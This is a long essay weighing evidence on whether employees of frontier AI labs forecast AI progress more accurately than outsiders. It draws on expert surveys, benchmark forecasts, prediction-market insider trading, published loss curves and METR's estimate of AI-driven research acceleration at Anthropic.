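The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same panel five or six questions a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of the project, known as LEAP. Answers came from 339 experts (119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy.

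Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on every forecast that had a clear bearing on the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the groups do not differ systematically and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic. The 12 extra differences are hard to interpret because many comparisons involve the same people answering the same question for different years.

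However, tests on groups this small can easily miss a moderate difference. With 76 people in each group, the groups have to differ by almost half a standard deviation for a test to detect the difference four times in five. Most of the 76 people in industry were also not insiders. Only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. A difference between those 20 and the computer scientists would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be detected as reliably.

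Lab employees were also less willing to take part. Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the people the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave lab employees' answers extra weight, which raised their share to 16%. This adjusts for how few of them answered but not for their reasons for declining, which may have included knowing too much about their labs' plans.

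The panel's best-known result is that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of labs do. The lab heads had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, whereas the average expert gave 23% to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. But the lab heads never answered the panel's question, which was what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The 23% is therefore not really a probability, since someone certain of rapid progress might still expect half the panel to call it moderate. Readers pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

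### Two rounds that AI soon overtook

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

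The set had only 15 problems, and no model had solved more than one when the panel answered. The median expert in effect expected a model to solve two in 2026 and five by 2030, but GPT-5.2 solved five within weeks. One reader noted that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before.

Some people at OpenAI were probably testing GPT-5.2 while the survey was open, so inside knowledge should have been very useful. But the institute's account gives one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether the OpenAI employees on the panel gave higher forecasts than the others, or whether any of them had seen the model.

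Something similar happened the next spring, when the panel forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, although in the XPT the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters.

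### Other surveys of experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put one set of questions to 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 in AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and of the 4,866 experts they contacted, only 147 finished it. (They later excluded some who did not meet their criteria.)

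The groups gave similar median forecasts for annual US economic growth up to 2030, all 2.4% or 2.5%. Their forecasts differed more for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress. The industry and policy respondents, whom Karger and colleagues mostly combined as "AI experts", expected growth of 5.3% a year, while the economists expected 3.5%.

Opinions differed more within the groups than between them. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Whether someone works on AI is therefore a poor guide to how fast they expect it to advance. Combining people who build AI with people who study its regulation also hides any difference between them.

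The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, with 2,778 researchers in a round published in 2024. They include researchers from both universities and companies, but no published score seems to compare the accuracy of the two groups. When Scott Alexander checked the 2022 survey against events, he used the median of all respondents.

Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative in ways other than where they work. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey had less experience and fewer citations than nonrespondents, and that such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. If company researchers were also younger on average, a simple comparison with academics would partly reflect their difference in age.

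### The forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest's survey drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks at the end of 2025 were mostly good.

| Benchmark | Record given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
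|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The one clear miss was Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely reasons: some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought labs would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny they would bring. A lab employee might have had a better idea of whether labs would publish. Respondents also started from too low a figure, because the organisers gave the record as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured o1 at 45%.

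OpenAI employees had an unusual advantage on FrontierMath. Their company had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions, and to o3's results before they were announced. The survey's published results aren't broken down by employer, so they don't show whether any OpenAI employees took part or how well they did.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmark results than those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If lab employees turn out to be more accurate on one-year benchmark questions, their general optimism about AI progress may not be the reason.

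Respondents who gave 80% ranges were also reasonably well calibrated on the benchmarks. The outcome fell inside 70% of their ranges for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. They did worse on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges included the outcome. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some of that error came from missing information. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the right starting point. Finance staff at the labs knew the right starting point, but they would still have had to foresee revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

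### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

One well-documented comparison involves only two people, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano had left OpenAI early in 2021. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI risk for decades, never worked at a frontier lab. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the human time limits.

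In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a final probability of 8%, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on it, gave at least 16%. According to OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), one of the company's models reached the gold medal standard in July 2025 under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Christiano later confirmed that the event had happened.

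Yudkowsky came closer, but neither did well. Yudkowsky's 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Christiano had proposed measuring the difference in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

An observer who had trusted both equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% forecast of failure was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Each win is worth one bit, so Yudkowsky would need about five independent wins before the observer should trust him more than 20 times as much. Christiano thought even doubling could be too much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

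The bet mostly tested judgement, because Christiano had left OpenAI most of a year earlier and could not have seen anything there that revealed a model from 2025. He had never worked on theorem proving and thought there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His 8% was close to the 8.6% that XPT experts gave a year later. Still, Christiano, who had worked at a lab, was the less optimistic of the two, so time at a lab doesn't always make people expect too much.

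Others gave better forecasts. One commenter said 30%, and another reported selling shares in a play-money prediction market until its probability fell from 58% to 40%. That market had few traders and behaved oddly at first, so its early prices may not reflect much thought.

### Whether working at a lab helps

No published data show whether frontier lab employees forecast AI more accurately than outsiders who answer the same questions on the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute is in the best position to find out, and it plans to publish accuracy scores for each group on its panel as more questions resolve.

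Two groups with the same median forecast will be equally accurate whatever happens, so we already have a partial answer. If the forecasts of the panel's industry respondents resemble those of its economists and computer scientists, working in the AI industry can't make a group's median forecast much more accurate. This is weaker evidence about frontier labs, whose employees were only a small part of the industry group.

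The best evidence that insiders do better comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which checks forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But the leaders chose which predictions to make, and progress was so fast that an optimist with no inside knowledge could have done just as well.

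A fairer test would compare the labs' employees with one another. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI probably have similar optimism about AI and a similar financial interest in it, but in late 2025 only OpenAI staff could have tried GPT-5.2 before its release. If they had forecast LiveCodeBench Pro much better than Anthropic staff, inside knowledge would be the most likely reason. The panel is probably too small for this comparison, with only 20 people from five companies.

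## How many months ahead insiders are

Without a scored comparison, estimates of how far ahead insiders are rest on the judgement of people who talk to them. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated that taking a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and learning whatever its staff normally learn, would be as useful for becoming better informed as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know as an outsider 2.5 months later.

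### What the crystal ball measures

The number is a guess. Buck asked some AI company staff, whose median view was similar, and said he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is also an unusually well-informed outsider, who hears rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. Most XPT forecasters would probably have learned much more from a job at a lab than he would.

The number is so low partly because the crystal ball shows news from every lab, while a job gives access to only one lab's secrets. As an invented example, suppose five labs produce equal amounts of news and each holds its news back for five months. An employee sees five months of news early, all from one lab. A crystal ball that looks one month ahead shows the same amount, one month of news from each of the five labs, so the job is worth one month.

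Buck was also considering what inside knowledge would help him make AI safer, not predict benchmarks. He thought the most valuable kind was how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do, followed by capabilities and then technical methods. A benchmark forecaster would rank these differently, because knowing how a lab shapes a model's character is of little use for predicting next year's MMLU record. The 2.5 months could therefore overstate or understate a forecaster's disadvantage.

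Several commenters on Buck's post thought he had left something out. One wrote that lab employees work on ideas for years before the lab knows whether they will succeed, and that these ideas, though many fail, are much more informative than what people post on Twitter. The same commenter believed that labs had kept many trade secrets, but could not reconcile this with how closely open-weight models seem to follow closed ones. Another objection was that employees learn by running their own experiments, which a crystal ball can't replace. Working at a lab may also create blind spots, since employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it. Buck noted that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, surprised most people at American labs.

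### The lags behind the estimate

Buck's examples range from one month to ten, but they measure different things.

| Case | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends | OpenAI announces it | 7 months |
| o1 | The Q* project is known to exist | OpenAI releases o1 | 10 months |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | People at OpenAI and Anthropic know them | DeepMind publishes them | Unknown |
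| Mythos | Anthropic starts using it internally | Anthropic publishes test results | 1 month |

The drop in insiders' lead from ten months with o1 to one month with Mythos overstates how much more open labs have become, because the o1 count starts from an early research result and the Mythos count starts only when Anthropic began to use the model.

Buck gives no source or date for the Chinchilla case. At OpenAI the lag was probably at most about two years, because Kaplan and colleagues were still giving the older advice in January 2020 and DeepMind published its correction in March 2022. Earlier access might not have helped forecasters much, since several of the XPT's participants drew the wrong conclusion from the Chinchilla paper even though all of them could read it.

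Some of what insiders knew would have lowered outsiders' forecasts. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability.

Even after Anthropic published its results for Mythos, outsiders disagreed about what they meant. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every month, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend in Epoch AI's capabilities index. An Anthropic employee could have started the same argument a month earlier, but the test scores alone would not have settled it.

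### Bets on unreleased products

People can bet on some of these secrets on prediction markets like Polymarket and Kalshi, where users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the sites had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets make prices more informative.

AI companies were less keen on insider trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI fired someone for using confidential information on Polymarket and other prediction markets. OpenAI's policies forbid this. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The Information found other companies rushing to stop their staff from doing the same, when bets on one OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million.

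Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that analysts flagged 77 suspicious positions dating back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet $309,486, or about $24,000 each. These traders seem to have had inside knowledge, though some may have noticed a public clue, and anyone who looks for suspicious bets after an event will mostly find the winning ones.

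In the largest known case, which did not involve AI models, US authorities charged a Google employee who had won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly with the help of the company's search data (Hively, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, 2026). By June 2026 the markets were trying to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

These bets show that a secret can be very valuable for a few days. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contract on a launch this week costs 20 cents and an employee knows the launch will happen. Each dollar the employee bets at that price returns five within the week. The purchases also push the price up, so outsiders watching the market learn part of the secret before the launch.

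Long-range secrets are much harder to profit from. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. An employee who was certain it wouldn't could have paid 85 to 89 cents for a contract that returned $1 a year later, a gain of 12% to 18%. Someone who knew a five-year hardware plan would have to wait longer, and the plan might change. Insiders may therefore know about long-range plans even if they bet mainly on launch dates.

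### Months of lead and years of error

Narayanan and his colleagues argued that a lead of a few months matters little in a three-year forecast. If outsiders get all their news seven months late but otherwise reason well, their forecasts should be about seven months behind, but many were years behind.

| Forecast | Error | Share that a seven-month lag would explain |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters on Olympiad gold | About 10 years | 6% |
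| XPT experts on Olympiad gold | About 5 years | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey on five tasks ChatGPT could do | 4 to 10 years | 6% to 15% |
| XPT superforecasters on the cost of the largest run | About 29 months | 24% |

The last row converts an error in dollars into months. The forecast was too low by a factor of 8.6, and costs that grow 2.4-fold a year take about 29 months to rise that much.

This calculation works if the hidden news only extends a trend that outsiders already know. It fails if the news would have changed their view of how fast the trend is rising. Suppose progress really happens at a rate g, but an outsider expects a rate g′, treats news that is L months old as current, and forecasts h months ahead. The forecast then falls behind by

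L + h × (1 − g′/g) months.

If the outsider has the right rate, the second term is zero and the error equals the lag. But an outsider who expects half the true rate, has news that is seven months old and forecasts 26 months ahead will be 7 + 13 = 20 months behind. If the hidden news would also have corrected the rate, secrecy caused all 20 months of error.

XPT teams expected slow growth because they thought costs were stuck at around $10 million, so knowing GPT-4's cost could have changed their forecasts. Knowing its results in maths contests would not have helped, since they gave no hint that AI would soon win a gold medal. GPT-4's secrecy could excuse a poor ten-year forecast made in October 2022, but not the same forecast made a year later, when the information was public.

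One reply is that insiders have a much longer lead on plans and ideas than on finished models. Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI stayed secret for 22 months, three times as long as GPT-4 did. Labs also plan their hardware years in advance, though Anthropic has now published some of its commitments. If the commenter on Buck's post is right, employees can watch a research idea develop for years before the public hears of it.

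But an early view of a plan is less reliable than a test score. In 2017 OpenAI's staff could see that their leaders wanted far more compute, but largely for games. In 2019 Amodei gave scaling only about a 50% chance of continuing to work. Knowing a lab's budget also helps much more in forecasting its spending than its models' capabilities, because even a large error about compute changes the expected loss only slightly. The reply is therefore strong for spending, but for benchmarks it depends on whether employees could tell which of their lab's ideas would work.

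### Unreleased models in late 2026

Buck expected competition to shrink insiders' lead at first, but thought the lead would grow later if AI began to speed up research at one company. In early 2026, labs already had internal models that were stronger than the best public models. METR tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026), and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises the results for mid-February to mid-March. The best public models could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, while internal models could probably manage 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, the public models managed 1.5 hours and the internal ones probably 3 to 4. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours.

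More precise figures came out on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan had also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published his company's curve in November, and Kaplan said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he was responding in kind. Both men wanted measures that labs could use to agree on limits to AI development. The measure is often called perplexity, a form of the loss that gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

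The curve included three models that Anthropic had not released. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
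| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released by 4 December | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In September Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released when Kaplan published the curve. The internal model from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. The internal models gained 3.5 points a month from August to November, and at that rate a 6.9-point lead equals about two months of progress. This is close to Buck's guess, but he was estimating something broader, and the comparison rests on only one company's index.

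OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model. Its loss on the company's own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model.

Outsiders learned of both companies' November models within weeks. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged a drawback, which is that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands. But loss curves can leave out the most important kind of news, because labs measure this loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produced the reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. An outsider who had seen OpenAI's loss curve in early 2024 would have found no sign of o1 in it.

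Outsiders had also been wrong about Anthropic's training compute, this time by guessing too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 paper, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. The 10²⁶ figure is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he says now contribute more to capability than the size of a single run does. If he is right, tracking data centres has become less useful for predicting what the next model can do.

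Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on other subjects: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Both companies have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. But outsiders may have to wait longer to use the models. Employees at both companies fear that their strongest models are too powerful to release safely, according to an Axios story relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026).

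### The forecast update of November 2026

A few months' worth of inside information changed some well-known forecasts by more than a year that autumn. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

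Outsiders would have struggled to work this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers still can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster.

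Anthropic had reached a similar estimate months earlier. In its August risk report, which covers events up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Some people at Anthropic were therefore about three months ahead of the public.

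The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who entered Steinhardt's contest. Its forecasts had hardly changed by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group's main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo expected this soonest, and gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

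On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in their forecasts. The forecasters calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by that month had been less than 4%.

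So a secret about three months old moved Kokotajlo's forecast by at least a year, because it changed his estimate of the rate of progress. The new forecasts may be wrong, but they show that learning something a few months early can greatly change a long-range forecast.

Forecasters could have learned some of this from public statements. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts and was surprised that others made large ones. People at the labs had been saying that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders had reason to discount what labs said, since lab leaders had often named dates that were too early. METR's report gave them a similar claim from people who had seen the data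 and didn't work for Anthropic.

Others thought forecasters were now overreacting. Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* he argued that they concern AI's ability to automate AI research. They leave open, in his view, whether such AI would soon surpass experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. He also thought more compute for experiments had probably driven part of the acceleration.

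Public evidence has moved the same group's forecasts by as much. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of public benchmark results, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
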